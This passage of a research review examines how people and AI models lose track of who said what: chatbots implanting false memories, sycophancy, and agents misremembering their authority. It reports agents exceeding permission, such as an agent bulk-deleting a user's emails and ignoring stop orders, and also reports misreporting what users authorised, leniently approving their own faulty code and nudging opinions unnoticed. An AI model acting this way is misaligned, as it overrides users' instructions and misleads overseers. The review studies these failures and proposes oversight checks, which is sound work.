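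A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports for chatbots that side with the user. A participant who agrees that "the AI was biased" may therefore still have been influenced by it.

### False details in people's memories

People can also come to believe an AI's false account of an event. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter had no interview. The others answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

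The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot running GPT-4 that also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. Everyone then answered questions about the video, and answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants accepted:

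| Interview | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% comes from an average of 1.82 details out of five, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot accepted as many false details after a week as they had at first. The gap between them and people who had no interview shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, because people without an interview accepted almost twice as many as before. The first round of memory questions may have contributed to that increase, since it mentioned the false details to everyone.

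The experiment meets the first two conditions, but participants never had to say where a detail came from. One participant told the chatbot interviewer they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. They may have come to remember one, or may just have believed what an official-looking chatbot said about the evidence. Asking participants to choose between "I saw it in the video", "the interviewer mentioned it", "both" and "neither" would separate a false memory from trust in the interviewer.

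The confidence ratings don't resolve this question either. Chan and colleagues found that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as with no interview (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). But every accepted detail scored at least 1, so the no-interview average must include zeros for details people had not accepted. Part of the difference therefore reflects how many false details people accepted, not how sure they were of them.

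*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people remember where information came from. After reading a news article, each of the 180 participants did nothing further, read an honest or a misleading AI summary, or discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

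The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. The study did not include a delayed test.

A participant who wrongly answered yes had misattributed the chatbot's claim to the article. This is different from mistaking the AI's claim for one's own. The answer may also have been a reasonable inference, because someone who trusted the chatbot to describe the article correctly could answer yes without remembering the point.

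### Whether people recognise that an AI changed their judgment

In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said had helped them with what had changed their judgment. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary of the reviews or the reviews themselves, then the other. They rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure the effect of each source. The researchers had reversed the opinions in some summaries, for instance turning praise for a camera's autofocus into complaints.

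The AI summary had more influence when people saw it first, and only the reviews could replace a first impression. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes affected their ratings more. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", but their evidence that it was unrecognized is indirect, because a shopper can find reviews more helpful and still know that the summary determined their opinion.

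The third condition is weaker still in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by Teng, Zhong and colleagues. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. The average rating of the acts that people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had judged some acts mildly, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

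Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change could be ordinary drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants liked the persuasive chatbot as much as a neutral one and found it equally convincing. But participants could have rated the two equally while fully aware of the influence. Asking them "Did either chatbot try to change your judgment?" would have been a better test.

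Even direct questions can produce unreliable answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that the position users thought an AI had taken differed noticeably from its actual position. Users who misjudge the AI's position can't reliably say whether they moved towards it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against manipulative chatbots and found that one kind of warning during the conversation made people comply less without making them measurably more aware of the manipulation. Participants who trusted AI more tended to comply more and report less awareness. People can also misremember notices, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where 29.5% of those who saw no AI label later remembered seeing one.

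Following an AI's advice is different from absorbing it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answers about 33% of the time, and they knew why they were doing so. Interacting with the AI also increased the bias in people's own judgments, which is the result that bears on absorption.

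The main studies compare as follows on the three conditions:

| Study | View moved | AI caused it | Credited to self, or influence denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the deniers may not have moved |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes, measured against earlier opinions | Yes | Probably |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: credited to the article |
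| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Indirect: ratings of helpfulness |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Inferred from ratings of the chatbots |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Yes | At least half of it | No: people knew they were debating an AI |

The entry "at least half of it" is a lower bound because every participant talked to the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how far opinions would have moved without it. But revealing the chatbot's aim removed about half the shift, so that half must have depended on how people received its arguments.

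### When absorbing a claim is ordinary learning

Someone could accept all these results and see nothing wrong. A person who hears an argument, weighs it and changes their mind has learned something, and the conclusion is then their own. People can't name the source of most of what they know, and someone who learned from a chatbot that vinegar removes limescale loses nothing by forgetting where they learned it. A writer who says the assistant didn't change their thinking may even be right, if the facts persuaded them.

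Some evidence suggests that people who change their opinion after talking to an AI know that its arguments persuaded them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed with them. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less but often described its reasoning as stronger.

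Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains their result, because participants were unaware of the influence and the assistant's effect appeared from the first sentence instead of building up gradually. Neither point is decisive, since a good argument can persuade at once, and a person can weigh an argument without noticing that all the others favor the same side. The assistant also shifted people's opinions more than a list of its arguments did, which is stronger evidence. If only information mattered, the two should have had similar effects, unless people read the list less carefully.

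To test whether people learn from the assistant's arguments or just absorb its opinions, an experiment could have the assistant give good arguments to some participants and poor ones to others. People who weigh arguments should change their opinions less when the arguments are poor. If both groups changed their opinions equally and denied being influenced, it would be wrong to call the change learning.

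Even where people do weigh the arguments, forgetting the source can do harm in three situations.

Remembering that a claim came from an AI matters when the claim is wrong. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that the model had deceived them and gave them a second conversation that corrected every false claim. This was possible because the researchers knew what the model had said. A user who hears months later that a chatbot gave bad advice about a medicine has to remember which of their beliefs came from the chatbot. If they now think of the advice as common knowledge, they won't realize that the correction applies to it.

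The second case is when knowing the source would have lowered the user's trust. An assistant that offers only one side's arguments can mislead a careful reader with true statements, because the reader doesn't know what it left out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants discounted the chatbot's case by about half once they knew its aim. Users who learn the aim later can make the same adjustment only if they still know which arguments came from the chatbot. That may be one reason telling people about the bias after they had finished writing did not help in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment.

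The third is when somebody later counts the view as independent evidence. If two witnesses both mention a tattoo, an investigator will normally take the second statement as support for the first. But if both got the tattoo from the same interviewing chatbot, their statements together are no stronger evidence than the chatbot's claim. A committee can make the same mistake with opinions if it treats five members' agreement as five separate judgments when all five drafted their comments with the same assistant. Statements that the witnesses or members wrote before using the AI would show how many of them had reached the view on their own.

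## How misattribution changes sycophancy

A model, too, can count the same evidence twice. If the model suggests an explanation and the user later repeats it, the model may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

This is one of three ways in which confusion about sources could affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model is helping someone find out why a website keeps crashing, and guesses that the cache, a temporary store of data, is at fault:

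- Echo: the user says "I think it's the cache", having got the idea from the model, and the model counts this as independent support.
- Self-defence: the user finds evidence against the cache, but the model holds on to the explanation because it was its own.
- Misplaced deference: the model loses track of who made the guess, takes it for something the user reported, and defers to it.

Training a model to recognise its own claims could reduce misplaced deference, which happens only when the model does not treat the claim as its own. The same training could make self-defence worse, because the model has to see a claim as its own to defend it for that reason.

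*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models treat what they read as evidence, which is a reason to expect its source to matter. On this view, factual sycophancy occurs when a model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported word. The paper tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions they could answer, adding a statement that backed a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the statement came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, so seeking the user's approval is probably not the main cause.

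### Counting the user's echo as evidence

Suppose the cache is as likely as not to be the cause of the crashes, which makes the odds 1 to 1. The model then finds an error message that is three times as likely to appear if the cache is at fault as if it isn't. This figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds = 1 × 3 = 3

probability = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

The model tells the user, who later says, "I think it's the cache." If the model counts this as a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, it gets:

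odds = 1 × 3 × 3 = 9

probability = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

A user who is only repeating the model would have said the same thing if the model had been wrong, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability that the model is right is still 75%. Counting the repetition as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 90%, and counting two more the same way would raise it to almost 99%.

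When a user repeats a model's suggestion, the repetition is evidence that the suggestion is correct if the user has checked it or knows something about the subject. If a user would agree with 80% of correct suggestions and 60% of incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. Agreement would then raise the odds that a suggestion is correct from 3:1 to 4:1, or the probability from 75% to 80%. To calculate this, a model has to identify the suggestion as originally its own. The user may not be able to point this out, since people often forget that an idea came from an AI.

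Models treat a user's bare opinion as evidence. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without an opinion from the user. Every model became more accurate when the opinion was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. A model that answers X may simply have read the prompt correctly, since the question asks what "we" think and the user has just said what that is. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that models are especially easy to sway with views they supposedly share with the user. When the researchers kept "We think" but asked "What do you think the answer is?", accuracy fell by no more than 16 points.

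*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to the echo. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it what another, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, agreement from this adviser raised its confidence by about 1.1 times the ideal amount for independent evidence. Gemma does not seem to have discounted the agreement, even though the prompt had said that the adviser was trained on exactly the same data and so might be expected to share its mistakes.

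Even so, the adviser was not repeating an answer it had heard from Gemma. None of these experiments tested that kind of repetition, so they don't show whether models count their own answer twice when someone repeats it back.

Making models trust users less to reduce sycophancy can also make them trust credible sources less. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models switched to an answer endorsed by the user or by a credible source. On half of the questions, switching would correct a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. Discounting only the opinions that began with the model should avoid this problem, but it requires knowing which opinions those are.

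### Clinging to an answer because it is the model's own

The main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues tested self-defence. In some runs, Gemma could see its first answer when it made its final choice, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". In a separate experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first:

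| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Own answer, adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Answer credited to another model, all kinds of advice | 33.2% | 31.3% |

In psychology, choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. Seeing its own answer made Gemma much less likely to change it and raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. When a label swap credited the answer to another model (bottom row), the bias disappeared.

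In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying the answer it could see. Like Gemma, GPT-4o and o1-preview stuck to their answers more when they could see them.

The same experiments found an error in the opposite direction. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. For example, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should drop to about 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. A drop 2.6 times as large would take it to about 37%, and it would switch answers. The disagreement came from another AI, so a model that abandons a correct answer when challenged isn't necessarily deferring to the user, though it can look sycophantic.

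Gemma overreacted to disagreement, but its bias towards its own answers counteracted this. After disagreement, it was 30 points less confident than it should have been when its first answer was hidden, and 9 points too confident when that answer was visible. Removing this bias without also fixing the overreaction could therefore make a model easier to talk out of a correct answer.

The prompt stated which answer was Gemma's, so Gemma did not need to recognise it. The bias might be weaker in a long chat without such reminders, because Gemma 3 12B did badly when Ranjan and colleagues asked it to identify its own words after a delay. But *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's message, while stating who wrote it had little effect.

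Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the role label directly. They planted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning, and chose problems where the model then failed to correct it. They told the model to check its reasoning and name any mistakes. In other versions, they also repeated the wrong step, word for word, in a user message, a tool result or a system message presented as memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the mistake:

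| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the mistake inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors also didn't help Qwen, which named the mistake in just 3% of cases.

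These results show a failure to point out mistakes more than a tendency to defend them. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step, and relabelling barely changed final accuracy. Each setting had at most 30 problems, so only the large differences are reliable.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern: many models fixed errors presented as someone else's but missed the same errors in their own output. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89% on average, so the models mostly had the ability to correct themselves.

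### Removing the model's earlier replies

If models make errors because they stick to their earlier replies, removing those replies from the input should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder in maths problems whose details the user reveals one message at a time. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and built on it when its replies were left in.

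They also had an AI judge look for errors carried over from earlier replies in 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). Most often, the model had kept its earlier approach even though the user had corrected it or asked for something else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives an example in which the model wrongly assumes a prepaid balance is zero, and the error affects a later answer even after the user corrects it.

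When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopaedia passages of the same length, all the flagged errors they retested disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the passages contained no relevant mistake to carry over. The researchers also regenerated only the flagged replies, some of which might have come out correct on a second attempt even with the original history.

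Removing a reply changes the information available to the model as well as which text it treats as its own, so these experiments can't show that authorship caused the errors. One of the filler runs suggests that it may have contributed. GPT-5.2 treated filler that had been placed in its turn as its own writing, and apologised for its "earlier replies", which it called "unrelated garbage text".

Deleting the replies also has drawbacks. If a user asks for a change to the second paragraph, the model needs to see the draft. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that good earlier replies could also help a model follow easily overlooked requirements by restating them.

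### Deferring to the user about something the user never said

In misplaced deference, the model mistakes its own claim for the user's and then gives it more weight than it would give a claim of its own.

Two studies provide evidence for the first part. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test without feedback, models credited most of their own words to an outside source. Zhou and colleagues found a related error when a user had suggested an answer. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it had not.

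For the second part, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote short conversations in which the user and the assistant gave conflicting facts, such as different colours for the same object. Each party had the last word equally often. The researchers then asked the model for the fact and calculated:

user bias = (answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) ÷ (all answers matching either)

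GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they sided with the user about nine times in ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models had little or no bias. In the published version (2026), which covers 52 models, most instruction-tuned models strongly favoured the user, while reasoning models were close to neutral. Training on human preferences increased the bias, and training on reasoning reduced it.

Nothing in these conversations shows which colour is right, and a user may be entitled to decide. The results are different when the model can check the claim. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, moving a mistake from the model's reasoning to a user message made the model more likely to reject it. They also tested Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems it had solved correctly. When they planted a wrong step in the model's own reasoning, it ended up in the final answer 83% of the time, compared with 3% when they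 put the same step in a user message. The 3% was no higher than when they planted nothing. A model that mistook its own arithmetic for the user's might therefore check it more carefully.

Other comparisons don't settle the matter. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) presented the same belief in the first person, as the user's, and in the third person, as someone else's. The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to Seo and colleagues. But this compares the user's claims with a third party's, whereas misplaced deference depends on how the model treats the user's claims relative to its own.

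The effect is also unlikely to be larger than a model's deference to things the user really said. In Zhou and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions that users qualified with "but I'm really not sure" influenced frontier models' answers to trivia questions only 0.6% to 5.9% of the time. A tentative guess that a model wrongly credits to the user should have a similarly small effect, provided the model still treats it as tentative.

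Misplaced deference is more of a concern for things only the user can decide or know, such as a budget, a deadline or a preference. A model can recalculate 5 × 16, but it can't work out whether the user wanted the report to cover only Europe.

### Rewriting what was agreed

Bensen argues that altering the record of a conversation is a different failure from sycophancy. A sycophantic model yields to the user's position, while a model that misstates what the user said imposes its own version of that position on the conversation.

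In an invented example, a user says they absolutely do not want to get back into the specifications. The model replies that the user wants to dig into them again and calls this "a great move". The user now has to reopen a question the model presents as settled, and if they don't notice the reversal, they appear to agree with it.

The user's objection would help tell the two failures apart. A model that was only trying to agree should drop the claim, while one relying on an altered record may insist that the user said it, as Claude Code did when Dwyer denied asking it to publish the article.

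The example also shows how the failures can combine. The model praises the user for a decision they never made, and a user who enjoys the praise may not notice the error. If the model later plans its work around the specifications because "you wanted to return to them", it is deferring to a wish that came from the model itself. If the user then goes along with the plan, the model may treat that as further support.

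### How well supported each route is, and how to test them

| Route | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Measured | Gemma's bias towards its first answer disappeared when the researchers credited the answer to another model |
| Misplaced deference about claims the model can check | Unsupported | Models rejected mistakes more often under the user's label |
| Misplaced deference about the user's wishes or circumstances | Plausible | Separate experiments support each part, but none of them combines the two |
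| Echo | Plausible | Models treat users' opinions as evidence, but these experiments did not have users repeat the model's own suggestions |

The evidence for self-defence comes from short tests, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in a long chat with a current model is uncertain.

One label-swap experiment could test all three routes. The tester would take real conversations in which the model made a claim and prepare four versions of each, with the claim worded identically:

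| Version | What happens next | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the claim | Contrary evidence arrives | Become less confident |
| The user makes the claim | The same evidence arrives | Become less confident |
| The model makes the claim | The user repeats it and adds nothing | Stay as confident as before |
| The model makes the claim | The user says they had reached the same view before the chat | Become more confident |

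The model shows self-defence if it gives up the claim less readily when the claim was its own, and deference if it does so less readily when the claim came from the user. The test for the echo is whether a repeated claim raises the model's confidence as much as an independent one does. The experiment should include both checkable facts and matters that only the user knows, because the results so far suggest that models treat them differently.

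*Turn Surgery*, a method from *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), could supply the conversations. It replaces one of the model's replies at a time and replays the user's recorded messages. The tester would have to leave out conversations in which a later user message no longer makes sense.

Swapping the label shows how the model would respond if it believed the claim was the user's, but not how often it makes that mistake. To measure that, the tester should also ask the model who made the claim, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect whether the model corrects the claim. Suppose a model credits 40% of its own guesses to the user, and labeling a guess as the user's makes the model 20 percentage points less likely to correct it. Misattribution would then prevent a correction for about 8% of its guesses (0.4 × 20 points).

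Researchers could cause misattribution deliberately in open-weight models. Li and colleagues edited models' internal states and made some models treat their own messages as the user's, without changing the text. If a model edited this way became less willing to correct its own guess about what the user wants, that would be direct evidence of misplaced deference.

The experiment would need many more conversations than the 30 problems per setting that Chen and colleagues used. If a model corrected 50% of claims under one label and 30% under the other, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 24 points with 30 separate conversations per label and about 7 points with 400.

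## How misattribution weakens human oversight

Human oversight depends on getting two attributions right. An approval has to come from somebody entitled to give it, and reviewers have to know which judgments are their own and which came from the AI. There are three ways for this to fail:

- The model acts on an approval nobody gave. The log shows the action but no earlier message in which the user permitted it, as when Claude Code published Dwyer's draft article.
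- The model tells a reviewer that the user asked for something they did not. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent also deletes a failing test and writes "removed at the user's request" in its description of the change. A colleague who reviews the change never saw the conversation, so the sentence looks like any other.
- A reviewer signs off a conclusion that the AI supplied, believing they reached it alone. The signature looks the same either way. The only visible sign may be that the reviewer has no notes from before they read the AI's assessment.

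### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. A screenshot shows her ordering the agent to stop three times in three minutes. She finally ran to the computer to shut it down.

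Yue's explanation is plausible, but only the compaction summary could confirm it. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts, so it may have extended that job to the new inbox. Losing the instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, unless those messages reached the model too late.

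Yue later reminded the agent that she had told it to wait for her approval, and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is weak evidence that the rule had survived compaction, because her question contained the rule. The agent may have repeated it back to her, found it in a saved copy of the conversation, or had it in its input all along. The rule would have been in its input while it was deleting her emails only in the last case. A question that didn't state the rule, such as "What did I tell you about deleting emails, and in which message?", would have been more informative.

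### Misremembered and exceeded authority

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and a rule not to act until told to. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user message such as "continue" then told the agent to carry on, without permitting any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The published counts imply this split:

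| Rule in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

In one session, the summary left out the rule and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. Anyone reading that summary would think the user had ordered the deletions.

An agent working from such a summary misremembers its authority, because its record of what the user allowed is wrong. An agent exceeds its authority when it has the right record and goes further anyway. Vogel (2026) describes what looks like an example in *EqualAI CEO*. An investor asked an assistant to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. An agent may also never check what it was allowed to do. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that when the open models it tested on airline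 bookings broke the rules, it was usually for this reason.

If an agent oversteps because its record of what it may do is wrong, correcting the record should stop it, but an agent that oversteps despite an accurate record needs firmer limits on what it can do. Restoring a missing rule helps distinguish the two cases. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30, so the missing rule seems to account for more than half of the violations. In the other 13, the agent seems to have exceeded its authority, but it still had the same summaries, and some of those may have listed deletion as its task.

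Compaction tends to make this problem worse because prohibitions disappear more often than tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed 269 user requirements through compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the work, and the work can continue without the prohibitions.

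*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compaction is dangerous in itself or only when the summary omits the user's limits. Agents never overstepped when the summary kept those limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out. The 87% comes from scenarios chosen because they often produced failures, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### What the 19.2% figure measures

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill) reports tests of four models on 286 tasks, with three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside the authority the user had given it.

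Each task came with a list of forbidden actions, and this figure is based on another model's judgments of whether the agent had taken any of them. The judge did not assess who the agent thought had given permission, so the figure is not a rate of misattribution. In one run, the user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. It could have done this even if it remembered its instructions perfectly.

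Some of the tasks could lead an agent to misremember what it was allowed to do, because an expired instruction still seemed to apply, a limit was easy to lose in a lot of material, or somebody had forged an approval. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for these tasks. The runs also lasted at most 35 turns, so they provide little evidence about long conversations. To estimate how much misattribution contributed, a researcher could search the 1,315 runs with violations for places where the agent claimed to have a permission before acting on it.

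### When the agent reports what the user wanted

A reviewer who took no part in the conversation often depends on the agent's account of it, and that account may come from stored memories. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such memories with 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same claim came from another source, such as a tool or the assistant, and the user never endorsed it.

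The researchers tested each of seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unendorsed claims entered memory with more authority than their source justified. On average, 17.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority, 8.2% entered with their proper status, and the rest never entered memory. So about two thirds of the unendorsed claims that entered memory had gained authority.

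When a memory did not record its source, agents could not tell afterwards whether the user had authorised an action. They carried out 50.3% of unauthorised actions and 49.4% of authorised ones. When the text of the memory named the source, they still carried out 40.5% of the unauthorised actions.

These histories were artificial, so they don't show how often agents misreport a user's wishes in practice. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 overstated what a user had authorised.

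### Asking a model to review its own work

Reviewers may also ask the agent whether its work is correct, but the answer is less reliable if they ask in the same conversation. In one test, Khullar and colleagues had models write code changes and rate their correctness. When the model saw the changes in a new conversation, it rated a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a change in the message after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single reply.

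Most of the extra leniency went to faulty code, where a reviewer most needs an accurate answer. In another test, planted comments had led the models to write insecure code. The models were up to five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own earlier work.

In a new conversation, saying who wrote the code usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Such labels had a larger effect in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, so it is safest to paste the work into a new conversation without saying who wrote it. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency.

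The leniency was often weaker or absent when another model or a person had written the work in the model's turn. Testing an AI reviewer on a fixed set of examples can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be on its own work. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 in short exchanges, so the effect may be larger or smaller in long conversations with newer models.

### When the reviewer's judgment came from the AI

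A human review catches most when it is independent of the AI's. In an invented example, an AI misses 10% of faulty changes, and a human reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss:

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If the reviewer always adopts the AI's conclusion, both miss 10%. If the reviewer adopts it half the time and otherwise works independently, both miss:

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6%

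An organisation that assumes independence would expect 2% in all three cases. The reviewer may sincerely confirm that the judgment was their own, but experiments on writing give reason to doubt such assurances. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words later claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. Writing up an AI's finding for a review is similar work, though a reviewer who signs within minutes should remember the finding's source better than someone asked a week later.

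### Checks a reviewer can apply

Approval is safest when the user gives it outside the conversation, for example through a button that only the user can press. The software should show the exact action, such as "delete these 214 emails", and take the details from the command itself, because the agent's description could be wrong. It should run the command only after the user confirms. A false "yes" in the conversation then has no effect, and the check works whether the agent has misremembered its authority or exceeded it.

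The evidence for this check is indirect. Wang and colleagues' agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was back in the conversation, so a written reminder is not enough. The main drawback of the check is that it interrupts people. Those who get many requests may approve them without reading them or, like Dwyer, switch them off. Limiting the check to actions that are hard to undo reduces the number of requests.

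Reviewers can keep their judgment separate from the AI's by writing down a verdict and the main reason for it before they open the AI's assessment. The best support for this comes from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, in which opinions recorded weeks earlier revealed a shift that most participants denied. In the experiment with Amazon products, an AI summary also had more influence on people who read it before the customer reviews.

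This check requires a full review without help, which removes much of the time the AI would have saved. Reviewers may also stick to a wrong first verdict because they have written it down. It takes less time to run the check on a random sample of cases and count how often reviewers switch to the AI's verdict, especially where the AI was wrong.

When an agent says the user allowed something, the reviewer can ask for the exact message and check it in the original transcript. The message counts as permission only if the user typed it before the action and it covers that action. The order matters because agents sometimes ask too late. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent asked the user a question in 313 of the runs with violations, and in 214 of those 313 it asked only after its first forbidden action.

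Zhan and colleagues tested an automated form of this check. A model identified the main message behind each stored memory, and software looked up who had sent it. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the number of authorised actions that succeeded hardly changed (139 before, 140 after). But the software relied on the role labels, so it could still have treated a document pasted into a user message as the user's decision, an error that a person can catch by opening the message.

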